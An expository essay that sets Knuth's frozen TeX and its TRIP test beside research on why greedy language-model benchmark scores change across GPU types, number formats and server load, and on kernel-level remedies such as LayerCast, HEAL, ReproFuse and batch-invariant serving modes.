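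An archived release works only as long as some computer can still run it. Knuth's program is more likely to remain usable, because a future programmer can translate its published text for a new machine and use TRIP to check the translation. TRIP can't check the packages, since it doesn't use any of them.

### The case against freezing

Philip Taylor, of the University of London, thought the freeze would kill TeX. In *The Future of TEX*, Taylor (1992) argued that computer languages, like natural ones, must "evolve, or die". Fortran had survived by changing a great deal, while Algol 68 had stopped developing and nearly vanished. He conceded that Cobol and Lisp had lasted with little change, but thought they survived in specialized niches. Meanwhile, programs such as PageMaker and QuarkXPress let people lay out pages with a mouse.

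Taylor's more specific complaint was that Knuth had frozen the limits of 1970s computers along with the program. TeX looks for the best line breaks over a whole paragraph but chooses page breaks one page at a time because, according to the manual, the computer doesn't have enough fast memory for several pages. By 1992 memory was far cheaper. TeX also breaks a paragraph into lines before it determines where the page will end, so it can't reflow the last few lines around a picture at the top of the next page. An author also can't make TeX treat three hyphenated lines in a row as worse than two.

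Taylor didn't want to give up reproducibility, and counted portability and deterministic behavior among the fundamental features of TeX. The proposal was for two new programs. One would be a modest extension of TeX that stayed compatible with existing documents, perhaps with a switch to turn the additions off. The other would be a completely new typesetting system. Taylor worried most that under this plan the community might split over rival successors.

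Knuth had answered two years earlier that he wanted other people to be able to build on something that would never change, though he did not claim to have found the best solution to every problem. In 2021 he repeated another argument, first published in 2008, that anything nontrivial can be improved but still won't be optimal afterward, so there is always a reason to change it again. Even an accurate list of deficiencies like Taylor's can therefore never show that this is the right time to reopen the program. The same argument applies to an AI benchmark with faulty questions, although a wrong answer key does more harm to a score than a clumsy page break does to a book.

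Other people built TeX's successors under other names. e-TeX added commands to Knuth's program and came with its own conformance test, which *The e-TRIP manual* describes and which is modeled on TRIP. pdfTeX produces PDF files without a separate driver. TeX Live (2021) lists pdfTeX's version as 3.141592653-2.6-1.40.22, which combines the version numbers of TeX, e-TeX and pdfTeX, in that order. pdfTeX was still gaining new commands that year. XeTeX and LuaTeX can handle the characters of all the world's scripts.

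The successors build on the original TeX to different degrees. When Knuth finished the 2021 corrections, the TeX Live team merged them into most of the successors by updating change files. Berry (2021) reported in *tuneup21 from Don Knuth* that TRIP and the other tests passed. LuaTeX no longer uses Knuth's Pascal text, so its maintainer had to make the corrections separately.

By 2018, according to the TeX FAQ's *What is the future of TeX?*, pdfTeX was the standard program for most users. Taylor was therefore right that people would want more than the frozen program offered. But TeX didn't die. People who need Knuth's version can still get it, and they can tell from its name which program they are running.

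In a message titled *inconsistency between pdftex and tex*, Taylor (2003) later relied on that rule too, objecting to software that was called TeX but treated a comment at the start of a file as an instruction. Knuth reserves the name for systems that are "fully compatible with each other", and Taylor considered this the key phrase. On that reading, a program that passes TRIP can still lose the right to be called TeX if it handles even one line of a document differently.

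## One model on twelve hardware configurations

A programmer who moves TeX to a new machine can run Knuth's TRIP test and compare the output with his. Language model benchmarks have no such test, and many researchers assume they don't need one when they use greedy decoding, because it involves no randomness. Yuan and colleagues checked this assumption by giving the same models the same questions on different hardware.

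Each model ran on two types of Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), the A100 and the L40S, and was split across either two or four of them. The batch size, which is the number of requests the software processes together, was 8, 16 or 32. This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 configurations. People who repeat a published test often have little control over these settings because they have to use whatever machines are available.

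Two of the four models were DeepSeek reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is based on Alibaba's Qwen, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is based on Meta's Llama. The other two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answer more directly. The five benchmarks were two sets of mathematics problems, AIME'24 and the larger MATH500, and three difficulty levels of the programming test LiveCodeBench. Each model was tested on every benchmark in BF16, FP16 and FP32.

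### How far the scores moved

The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over the twelve configurations, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and format | DeepSeek, Qwen-based | DeepSeek, Llama-based | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 in BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME'24 in FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME'24 in FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 in BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
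| MATH500 in FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| MATH500 in FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is almost three problems. The extremes are further apart. In BF16, the first model in the table solved between 11 and 16 problems (36.7% to 53.3%) on the six A100 configurations alone. Someone who saw only the lowest and highest scores could easily think they came from two different models. In FP32, the model solved 13 problems on each of the twelve configurations.

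MATH500 scores moved less, partly because the test is longer. Each of its 500 problems is worth 0.2 points, and changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. If verdicts on individual problems were equally unstable on both tests, the greater length alone would cut the standard deviation to about a quarter of the shorter test's. The first model also solves about 87% of MATH500, which leaves fewer borderline problems. On LiveCodeBench, the standard deviation of its BF16 scores was between 1.2 and 2.3 points.

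Answer length also varied. For the first model on AIME'24, the standard deviation of answer length on a single problem averaged about 9,190 tokens in BF16 and 5,990 in FP16, with answers limited to 32,768 tokens. In FP32 it was zero. For the two models that answer directly, it was about 210 and 120 tokens in BF16. Some researchers try to make reasoning models answer in fewer tokens, and a change of GPU could hide a real reduction or produce a false one.

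A repeatable score can still be a poor guide to what a model can do. Yuan and colleagues also ran the first model with sampling, 64 times per configuration, and it averaged about 54% on AIME'24 in all three formats. The FP32 greedy score was 43.3%, about 11 points lower. Some of the gap may be due to using greedy decoding instead of sampling, but the model also attempts each of the 30 problems only once in a single greedy run.

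### From a rounding error to a different answer

A different reduction order changes the last digits of a sum. These small differences carry through the model's layers to the logits. They matter only when the top two tokens are nearly tied, because those tokens can then change places.

Yuan and colleagues give an example of two BF16 runs whose answers were identical until one continued with "know" and the other with "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the second, "know" had 46.64% and "have" had 46.65%. After that, the two runs may try different methods, and one may make a mistake that the other avoids.

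The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the first run, the gap between "know" and "have" was ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125, which is also the distance between neighboring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could have closed the gap.

Probabilities are also least stable where near-ties occur. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions on three Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei chip, varying the other requests that ran alongside them. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The softmax formula explains much of this. If a token has probability p, a small change δ in its logit changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. The change is 0.25δ at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01δ at 0.99.

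How often a token flips depends on how many near-ties there are. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions. About 1% of the gaps were below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 was below 0.001. For small gaps, the share below any value x is roughly ρx, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17 depending on the model. If moving to another GPU shifts the gap by an amount d, the chance of a flip at one token is about

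p = ½ × ρ × d

The half accounts for shifts in the other direction, which only widen the lead. The chance of at least one flip in an answer of L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

In BF16, the median shift between GPU types was 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, this makes p about 0.003. A 100-token answer then has a 27% chance of diverging, and a 1,000-token answer has a 96% chance. Reasoning models are unstable because their answers are long. In Yuan and colleagues' BF16 tests, DeepSeek's Qwen-based model diverged on every AIME'24 problem, after an average of 46 tokens.

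Many token flips are harmless (replacing "the" with "that" may not change the final answer), so accuracy is a crude measure of the underlying noise. For the same model on AIME'24, token probabilities varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S, but the standard deviation of the score was 5.4 points on the A100 and 11.8 on the L40S. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the score depends heavily on which tokens happen to flip.

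### Why two types of GPU disagree

A GPU runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels, each performing one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Nvidia's cuBLAS library contains many kernels for matrix multiplication and picks one based on the GPU type and the shape of the matrices. These kernels differ in how they divide up long sums.

A kernel can split a sum into parts to use more of the GPU's processors. Cooper and colleagues tried a common rule that bases the number of parts on the number of processors. For one multiplication, the rule gave 2 parts on their A100, 8 on their L40S and 16 on their H100, a newer Nvidia GPU, so each GPU adds the same numbers in a different order.

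Some of the disagreement comes from the circuits. Most of the multiplication in a language model happens in special matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, explain that these units don't follow the IEEE 754 standard, because rounding after every addition would make the hardware more expensive. Manufacturers seldom document what the units do instead, so researchers work it out by feeding the units carefully chosen numbers.

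For BF16 inputs, the A100's unit adds eight products to the running total at once, and the H100's adds sixteen. Before adding, each unit lines up the numbers with the largest one and cuts off any digits past the 24th binary place after the point on the A100, or the 25th on the H100. Suppose the products are 1 and four copies of 2⁻²⁵, which add up to 1 + 2⁻²³. The A100 cuts each small product to zero and returns exactly 1, while the H100 keeps them and returns 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012.

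The matrix units of the A100 and the L40S behave identically in BF16 and FP16, although the GPUs belong to different generations. Yuan and colleagues had suggested that the A100 was less stable than the L40S because of differences in hardware arithmetic, but the later work points to the choice of kernels. Cooper and colleagues found support for this when they ran the same kernels on the matrix units of the A100, L40S and H100. The A100 and the L40S agreed on all nine multiplications, while the H100 disagreed with both on all nine.

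GPU arithmetic can follow consistent rules even when those rules are undocumented. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) described the rules they inferred for several Nvidia GPUs and simulated them on a CPU. The simulation matched the GPU bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. Knuth specified TeX's arithmetic before anyone implemented it, whereas outsiders had to work out the GPUs' rules from finished chips.

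Whole models are regular in the same way. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran models repeatedly with the same type of GPU, software versions, number format and division of work between GPUs. When the batch size was also fixed, the results were bit-identical, even on different physical cards rented from two cloud companies. The only exceptions were some kernels for models with weights compressed to integers. These kernels add partial sums in whatever order they arrive.

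The twelve configurations are therefore better described as twelve slightly different specifications than as one noisy computation. Recording the configuration lets others repeat a score if the same hardware and software are still available. Software versions matter as much here as they do for LaTeX packages. Cankaya found that upgrading CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5%, while upgrading from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100.

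### Making flips rare with FP32

The simplest way to get the same answers on different hardware is to use a number format with more digits. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. Otherwise, they advise sampling several times and reporting the average accuracy, average answer length and error bars.

Storing a model in FP32 takes twice as much memory as storing it in BF16, so the researchers designed a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. The conversion loses nothing because every BF16 number is also an FP32 number, and all the calculations run in FP32. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32. On the six A100 configurations, DeepSeek's Qwen-based model again solved 13 AIME'24 problems every time. Its MATH500 score varied between 86.6% and 86.8%, a difference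 of one problem.

LayerCast still leaves the choice of kernel to Nvidia's library. Cooper and colleagues ran seven test multiplications through it on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and none gave the same bits on all three. The differences were about four orders of magnitude smaller than BF16's rounding noise, so they rarely changed a token. With LayerCast, the median shift in the gap between the top two logits was 0.000018 between the A100 and the L40S. By the formula above, a 1,000-token answer has roughly a 0.1% chance of diverging, instead of 96%.

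Under the formula, reducing the noise to a tenth also reduces the flips to a tenth, so this remedy makes flips rarer but never eliminates them. Similarly, Knuth's allowance of 10 sp for rows of dots in TeX makes a wrong count unlikely but still possible.

FP32 is also slow, because the matrix units that make GPUs fast at running language models need 16-bit inputs. Yuan and colleagues reported that it takes about twice as long to run as BF16. But Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, found that FP32 with LayerCast took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token as BF16, depending on the model and the GPU.

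### Rounding less between operations

Zhu and colleagues found that nearly all of the error arises when kernels round their results to 16 bits. Even in a model that nominally runs in BF16, most kernels do their internal arithmetic in FP32 and round the result only when they write it to memory for the next kernel.

Rounding to BF16 can also magnify a tiny disagreement between two GPUs. If their FP32 sums differ in the last digit, both usually round to the same BF16 number. Occasionally the sums fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and the results differ by a whole BF16 step, which can be almost 1% of the value.

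The paper's method, HEAL, reduces this rounding while still using the fast 16-bit matrix units. It splits each number into a main part and a remainder, both in FP16. For example, FP16 would round 1.0003 to 1. HEAL keeps the 1 and stores the remaining 0.0003 separately, multiplied by 1,024 to give 0.3072. It multiplies both parts by the weights, divides the second product by 1,024 and adds the result to the first.

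HEAL uses a different method for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention has to keep many numbers in memory, and HEAL stores them as 16-bit integers, each representing a multiple of a small unit that it chooses for a group of values. This fixed-point storage with an adjustable unit is more precise for these values than a 16-bit floating-point format, because floating point uses some of its bits for the exponent.

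To test HEAL, Zhu and colleagues collected 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions and used FP32 answers from an H100 as the reference. They averaged the results over an A100, an H100 and AMD's MI300X, so their test also covers a second manufacturer. In BF16, between 8.0% and 16.5% of the answers differed from the reference, depending on the model. With HEAL, 0.06 to 0.10% differed, or about three to five answers. HEAL took 70 to 120% longer per token than BF16. On an A100, one 14-billion-parameter model took 108 milliseconds per token in BF16, 236 with HEAL and 1,332 in FP32 with LayerCast.

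In Zhu and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B, the share of changed answers fell from 9.70% in BF16 to 4.90% in FP16, then to 2.16% and 1.25% with partial versions of HEAL, and to 0.06% with the full version. They conclude that results need not be bit-identical as long as the error stays below a threshold at which answers start to flip, but these figures look more like a gradual decline than a threshold. This fits Cooper and colleagues' finding that no level of noise is completely safe.

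They also attribute the disagreement between GPUs entirely to rounding between kernels, which goes too far. Rounding gives the same output for the same input, so two GPUs that computed identical sums would still agree after rounding to BF16. Making the sums identical would therefore also solve the problem.

### Fixing the order of every sum

Cooper and colleagues take this approach in a system called ReproFuse. Like LayerCast, it stores weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32. But it replaces Nvidia's kernels for the linear layers, the multiplications by weight matrices that make up most of a model's arithmetic. The order of addition in the new kernels depends only on the shape of the matrices. ReproFuse follows four rules:

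1. Use only standard arithmetic. ReproFuse avoids the matrix units and relies on an ordinary instruction that multiplies two numbers, adds the product to a total and rounds once. IEEE 754 specifies every bit of the result.
2. Don't tune kernels to the machine. Programmers often let software try out many versions of a kernel and keep the fastest. The same search on the three GPUs picked the same version for only three of nine matrix shapes, and repeating it on one A100 changed the choice for one shape. ReproFuse uses settings that its developers chose in advance.
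3. Split long sums in a fixed way. The number of parts depends only on the length of the sum, and a second kernel always adds the partial sums in the same order.
4. Treat a request the same way at every batch size from 1 to 64. Other requests on the server then can't affect its result in the linear layers.

Cooper and colleagues switched the rules off one at a time to see what each contributes. Without the first rule, none of the nine test multiplications matched on all three GPUs. The kernels ran more than twice as fast, but their errors were over a hundred times larger. A programmer can also break this rule by accident. PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, has a setting that turns off the matrix units' reduced-precision format, but it doesn't affect kernels written in Triton, the language used for ReproFuse. In Triton, the programmer must turn the format off separately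 for each operation.

When they replaced the third rule with the usual method of adding partial sums as they arrive, most of the test cases gave 50 different results in 50 runs on the same GPU. Adding them in a fixed order was about 4% faster. The second rule slowed the kernels by 1.4% in the median case and 22% in the worst.

With all four rules in force, the seven multiplications that had differed under LayerCast gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100. Cooper and colleagues then ran three models on four benchmarks. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of the questions in each test produced different tokens on at least two of the GPUs. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%. With ReproFuse, all the answers matched except for one GSM8K question in one of the twelve model-benchmark combinations.

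The difference on that question began in the attention calculation, which ReproFuse doesn't control. It also doesn't control the encoding of token positions, the steps that rescale values between layers, or the selection of tokens. In the first layer of Qwen3-4B, the H100's attention kernel gave results that differed from the other two GPUs' by about 0.00000006. The difference grew through the later layers until two tokens were exactly tied on the H100, while one was slightly ahead on the A100 and L40S. This caused the only flip among 381,426 tokens, and the final answer was still the same on all three GPUs. The logits differed much more often. The gap between the top two was bit-identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% between these GPUs and the H100.

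ReproFuse also hasn't been shown to work in all twelve original configurations, because every test ran on a single GPU. Splitting a model across two or four GPUs also splits some of its sums, so the GPUs must combine their partial results in a fixed order too.

| | LayerCast | HEAL | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | FP32 arithmetic with Nvidia's kernels | Less rounding between kernels | FP32 arithmetic with a fixed order of addition |
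| What still differs between GPUs | Tokens, on up to 0.51% of questions | Final answers, on up to 0.10% of questions | Tokens, on up to 0.08% of questions |
| Speed | 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token as BF16 | 1.7 to 2.2 times as long per token as BF16 | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast |

HEAL's percentages are not directly comparable with the others, because two answers can agree even if their wording differs. ReproFuse is probably still several times slower than BF16 on an A100 or H100, where it was at most 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast. HEAL is more practical for someone who needs stable answers at a reasonable speed. ReproFuse is closer to TeX's method, because it specifies the calculation itself rather than relying on errors being small.

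### A date that looked like hardware noise

None of these remedies helps if the model receives a different prompt. While testing ReproFuse, Cooper and colleagues found that up to 37.6% of the answers from Meta's Llama 3.2 model differed between GPUs when all should have matched. The cause was the prompt template, which inserts the current date into the opening instructions. Some runs had continued past midnight, so the model received a different date with the same question. LaTeX's `\today` command similarly changes the date in an old paper when someone recompiles it.

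The error was easy to mistake for a hardware effect because 37.6% is within the range that BF16 rounding can cause. But it also appeared in repeated tests on the same GPU, and it affected both ordinary BF16 runs and supposedly reproducible ones. Comparing the input tokens before the output tokens would have revealed it. With the date fixed, Llama 3.2 gave identical tokens on all three GPUs with both LayerCast and ReproFuse.

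*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) describes a similar precaution for Llama 3.1. The researchers fixed the date and had their software check a digital fingerprint of the template each time it loaded. They had downloaded an unofficial copy of the model and confirmed that its weights were bit-identical to Meta's, but it came with the wrong template. When they repeated part of one experiment, 385 of 388 results agreed, and they attribute the other three to near-ties.

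## A thousand identical requests to one server

A model can also give different answers to the same question even when the GPU, the software and the weights stay the same. Horace He of Thinking Machines showed this in September 2025 by sending Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. The server returned 80 different texts, and the most common one came up only 78 times.

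The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". No text came up more than 78 times, so the larger group must have split again many times. When Thinking Machines repeated the test with kernels it had rewritten, all 1,000 texts were identical.

### Random timing is rarely the cause

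Many programmers thought this happened because of timing. A GPU runs thousands of calculations at once, and if each one adds its result to a total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on which calculations finish first. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, wrote in a note on the Thinking Machines article that he had believed this explanation "like many others".

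Some kernels do work this way. They use an instruction called an atomic add, which guarantees that every contribution is added to the total but does not guarantee the order.

But the forward pass, the calculation that turns the text so far into logits, normally contains no atomic adds. When there are many sums to compute, each of the GPU's processors can do whole sums by itself. When there are too few to keep the processors busy, a kernel can split each sum and combine the parts in a fixed order, as ReproFuse does. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time.

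Later work mostly supports this, with two exceptions. Cankaya found unrepeatable kernels for some compressed models that use atomic adds, but vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models on servers, used those kernels only when Cankaya turned off the usual one. In *BlockLock*'s tests on an H100, Nvidia's default attention kernel gave varying results for Qwen3-8B even when the request ran alone. At the 280th token of one answer, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, one BF16 step, and the top two tokens changed places. *BlockLock* doesn't establish whether a race between threads was responsible. Thinking Machines' statement that concurrency is "completely uninvolved" is therefore too strong, but it usually holds.

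### The server's load changes the sums

The batch size is usually what varies. A server processes many requests together because this makes much better use of the GPU. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave when their answers are complete, so the batch size can change from one token to the next.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this affects a sum. A GPU with two processors adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request, a fast kernel gives half the sum to each processor and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both processors have enough to do, so each adds up whole requests from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. Suppose the numbers are 1.0, 0.0027, 0.0016 and 0.0027, and every addition rounds to BF16. The total is 1.0078 if the request is alone and 1.0 if it shares the GPU with three others.

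Nothing in this process is random. A server that received the same requests at the same times would give the same answers, but its users can't see or control each other's requests. In Cankaya's tests, the answers depended on the number of other requests, not on their text. Someone who recorded the batch size at every step could therefore repeat a calculation exactly on the same type of GPU with the same software.

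In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a benchmark by running all the GSM8K questions through SGLang, another popular serving program, at three loads. They also tested SGLang's deterministic mode, which uses kernels like those from Thinking Machines.

| GSM8K accuracy | 8 questions at a time | 64 at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, normal mode | 93.71% | 93.93% | 94.01% |
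| Qwen3-30B, deterministic mode | 93.63% | 93.63% | 93.63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, normal mode | 94.69% | 94.92% | 94.62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, deterministic mode | 94.69% | 94.69% | 94.69% |

In normal mode, the load changed the text of 790 of Qwen's answers and 484 of Llama's. It changed the final answer on 33 questions for Qwen and 16 for Llama. The scores moved by only 0.3 points because most of these changes canceled out, but someone comparing two models question by question could mistake Qwen's 33 changed answers for real differences between the models.

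The deterministic scores are no more accurate than the others, because the mode always uses the same order of addition, which is one of many equally valid orders.

Changing the load disturbs the output about as much as changing the GPU. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared answers generated in batches of different sizes with a fixed reference. Before the two texts diverged, 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens flipped, depending on the model and the benchmark. The formula in the previous section gave about 0.3% for a change of GPU. Here too, most flips happened at near-ties.

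### Making three operations ignore the batch

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the kernel processes with it. Operations that treat each number separately usually have this property. Thinking Machines had to change the three that add up many numbers: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

Normalization rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, dividing each by the square root of the average of their squares. Computing that average requires a sum, and a kernel can assign each token's sum to one processor. This works well for large batches, but a small batch would leave some processors idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several of them. The simplest remedy is never to split the sums. This leaves processors idle when the batch is small, but the operation is quick in that case.

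A matrix multiplication kernel divides the table of results into tiles and gives each tile to one processor. If the table is 1,024 by 1,024 and each tile is 128 by 128, there are only 64 tiles, fewer than half the number of processors on an H100. A fast kernel would split the sums inside each tile to use the remaining processors. It may also switch to a different matrix instruction for small batches, and that instruction may add in a different order. Thinking Machines used one tile size and one instruction for every batch.

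Attention is the hardest of the three. For each new token, it computes a weighted sum over entries for all the earlier tokens, which the server keeps in a cache. The result must also not depend on how the server divides up the request. Suppose 80 entries are already in the cache, 48 are new, and the kernel works in blocks of 32. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached entries and two for the new ones. If all 128 entries are new, it needs four. Thinking Machines removed this difference by putting new entries into the cache before computing attention.

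When the cache is long and the batch is small, the kernel has to split the sum, because a single processor would take too long. The usual method is to use just enough equal pieces to keep the GPU busy. A cache of 1,000 entries might be split into four pieces of 250 on a lightly loaded server and two pieces of 500 on a busy one.

Always using four pieces would not solve the problem. The server can also process the 1,000th token together with the 200 tokens that follow it in the prompt. The cache then has 1,200 entries, the four pieces have 300 each, and the sum for the 1,000th token breaks in different places. Thinking Machines therefore fixed the size of the pieces instead of their number. With a size of 256, the sum over a cache of 1,000 entries breaks after entries 256, 512 and 768, however busy the server is.

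SGLang's developers adopted the method within two weeks and found that it also affects how a server splits long prompts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two 6,000-token prompts on a server that processes up to 8,192 tokens at once and computes attention in pieces of 2,048. Normally, SGLang would process the whole first prompt together with the first 2,192 tokens of the second. The cut would then fall 144 tokens into the second prompt's second piece, and its position would depend on the first prompt's length. In deterministic mode, SGLang stops after 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next round.

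### What the deterministic modes cost

A kernel that can't adapt to the batch size is slower. Thinking Machines' matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than Nvidia's library. To test a whole server, the company requested 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with normal vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds when that version had a better attention kernel.

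The 20% figure may be optimistic. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared the same kernels on one of the multiplications in Llama 3.1 8B. Nvidia's library reached 527 trillion operations per second, while the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion, which is 63% slower.

Both vLLM and SGLang now have a deterministic mode that an operator can turn on with a single setting. Estimates of how much it slows the server vary widely.

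| Source | Program and models | Time compared with normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, September 2025 | vLLM, Qwen3-8B | 1.6 times |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang, Qwen3-8B | 1.34 times on average |
| *BlockLock*, November 2026 | vLLM, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | 2.2 to 2.5 times |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | SGLang, Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.1 70B | 1.6 to 6.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM, Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.1 70B | 2.8 to 10.3 times |

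The workloads differ too much to show a trend, and some of the highest figures come from servers that received requests faster than the deterministic mode could handle them. On the GSM8K questions, at the two lower loads, SGLang's deterministic mode took roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times as long per token as normal mode. That slowdown is acceptable for a benchmark, though not for most commercial services. LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

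Much of the slowdown seems avoidable. Xin and colleagues point out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results still vary because the serving program chooses the kernel, and the number of pieces to split attention into, based on the batch. Their system, Detent, finds the few values through which the batch affects these choices and fixes them in advance. Six values were enough for Llama 3.1 70B and nine for Qwen3-30B. When tuned for the expected traffic, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal mode. Cankaya cites a report in which DeepSeek also claims minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels written for its V4 models.

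Detent's speed depends on choosing good values. With values tuned for a different kind of traffic, it took up to 4.2 times as long. The values also determine the order of addition, which can change the text, so anyone who publishes a score from such a system needs to include them in the specification.

### Where the modes still fail

vLLM's developers still label their mode a beta version. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* required an H100 or a newer Nvidia GPU, while the current edition also covers the A100 generation and some AMD and Intel chips. It lists the models that the developers have tested and warns that, when a model runs on several GPUs, some unusual layer sizes don't work yet. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, one of the three most common attention kernels can't reuse stored prompts in this mode.

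Sampling needs an extra step, because a standard random number generator may give a request different numbers if its place in the batch changes. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the seed determines a random amount to add to each token's logit, and the token with the highest total is chosen. If these amounts follow a suitable distribution, tokens are chosen in proportion to their probabilities. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers changed in all 20 of their tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule.

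LMSYS tested the deterministic mode by running prompts 50 times in different batches and counting the distinct texts. Normal mode produced as many as 18, while deterministic mode always produced one. Qin and colleagues used a stricter test that compares every bit of the logits. For Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed all 784 comparisons. SGLang's passed with one attention kernel, but with another it failed 381 of the 384 comparisons between tokens processed as part of a prompt and the same tokens generated one at a time.

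For Google's Gemma 3 4B, both programs failed some comparisons of every type. When only the batch changed, 65% to 86% of the logits matched, compared with 24% to 27% in normal mode. vLLM's list of tested models includes a Gemma 2 model but no Gemma 3. As with TRIP, passing a test doesn't guarantee correct results in cases outside it, such as other models or kernels. Qin and colleagues therefore wrote their own serving program, Vosti, and had a computer check a proof that it is deterministic. Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it runs on only one GPU and is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

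### Checking fast output afterward

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request on a server, even if only one needs to be repeatable. In their test, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text with the normal fast kernels and then checks it. The check relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most fast kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the size of the batch stays the same. LLM-42 therefore always checks the same number of tokens at once, and adds dummy tokens if there are too few. With a window of four tokens, it works like this:

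1. The server computes the first token of the answer without mixing the prompt with other requests, so this token is already repeatable.
2. The fast kernels generate three more tokens in whatever batch is running.
3. The model processes all four tokens again in one fixed-size calculation, which gives its own choice for each of the next four positions.
4. If the three fast tokens match these choices, the server keeps them and gains a fourth from the check. If the second one differs, the server keeps the first, replaces the second with the checked version, and discards the third.

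The server also replaces the cache entries from the fast run with those from the check, because small errors in them could affect later tokens. Every check yields at least one new token, so generation can't get stuck.

A larger window takes less work to check per token but wastes more work after a mismatch. The server had to regenerate 6.8% of its output with a 32-token window and 46% with a 256-token window. LLM-42 avoids this tradeoff by checking short windows from several requests together. In the test with eleven requests, it produced 911 tokens per second.

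This advantage largely disappears in a benchmark run, where every answer has to be repeatable. Xin and colleagues adapted LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and made all requests deterministic. Detent then produced 2.1 times as many tokens per second as LLM-42 on short conversations and 1.2 times as many on long documents.

Chu and colleagues reduce the checking by skipping tokens with a clear lead over the runner-up. Their method, MarginGate, checked 19% of the tokens from Llama 3.1 8B and 50% of those from a DeepSeek reasoning model, and every answer in their tests was repeatable. But they use trial runs on each model to decide how large a lead is safe, so the method could miss a rare flip at a token with a larger lead.

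CoRun relies on the same property of fast kernels but does no checking. It processes each prompt separately, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy requests. For 32 requests, generating the next token took 19.4 milliseconds with normal kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun.

### One GPU type and one software version

All these methods make a result repeatable on one type of GPU with one set of software. Zhao and colleagues explicitly exclude other hardware, kernel versions, number formats and numbers of GPUs from CoRun's guarantee, and Detent and Vosti have similar limits. An A100 and an H100 in deterministic mode could each produce 1,000 identical texts about Feynman, but the A100's text might differ from the H100's. Removing that difference takes something like ReproFuse. An update to vLLM or SGLang can also change the text.

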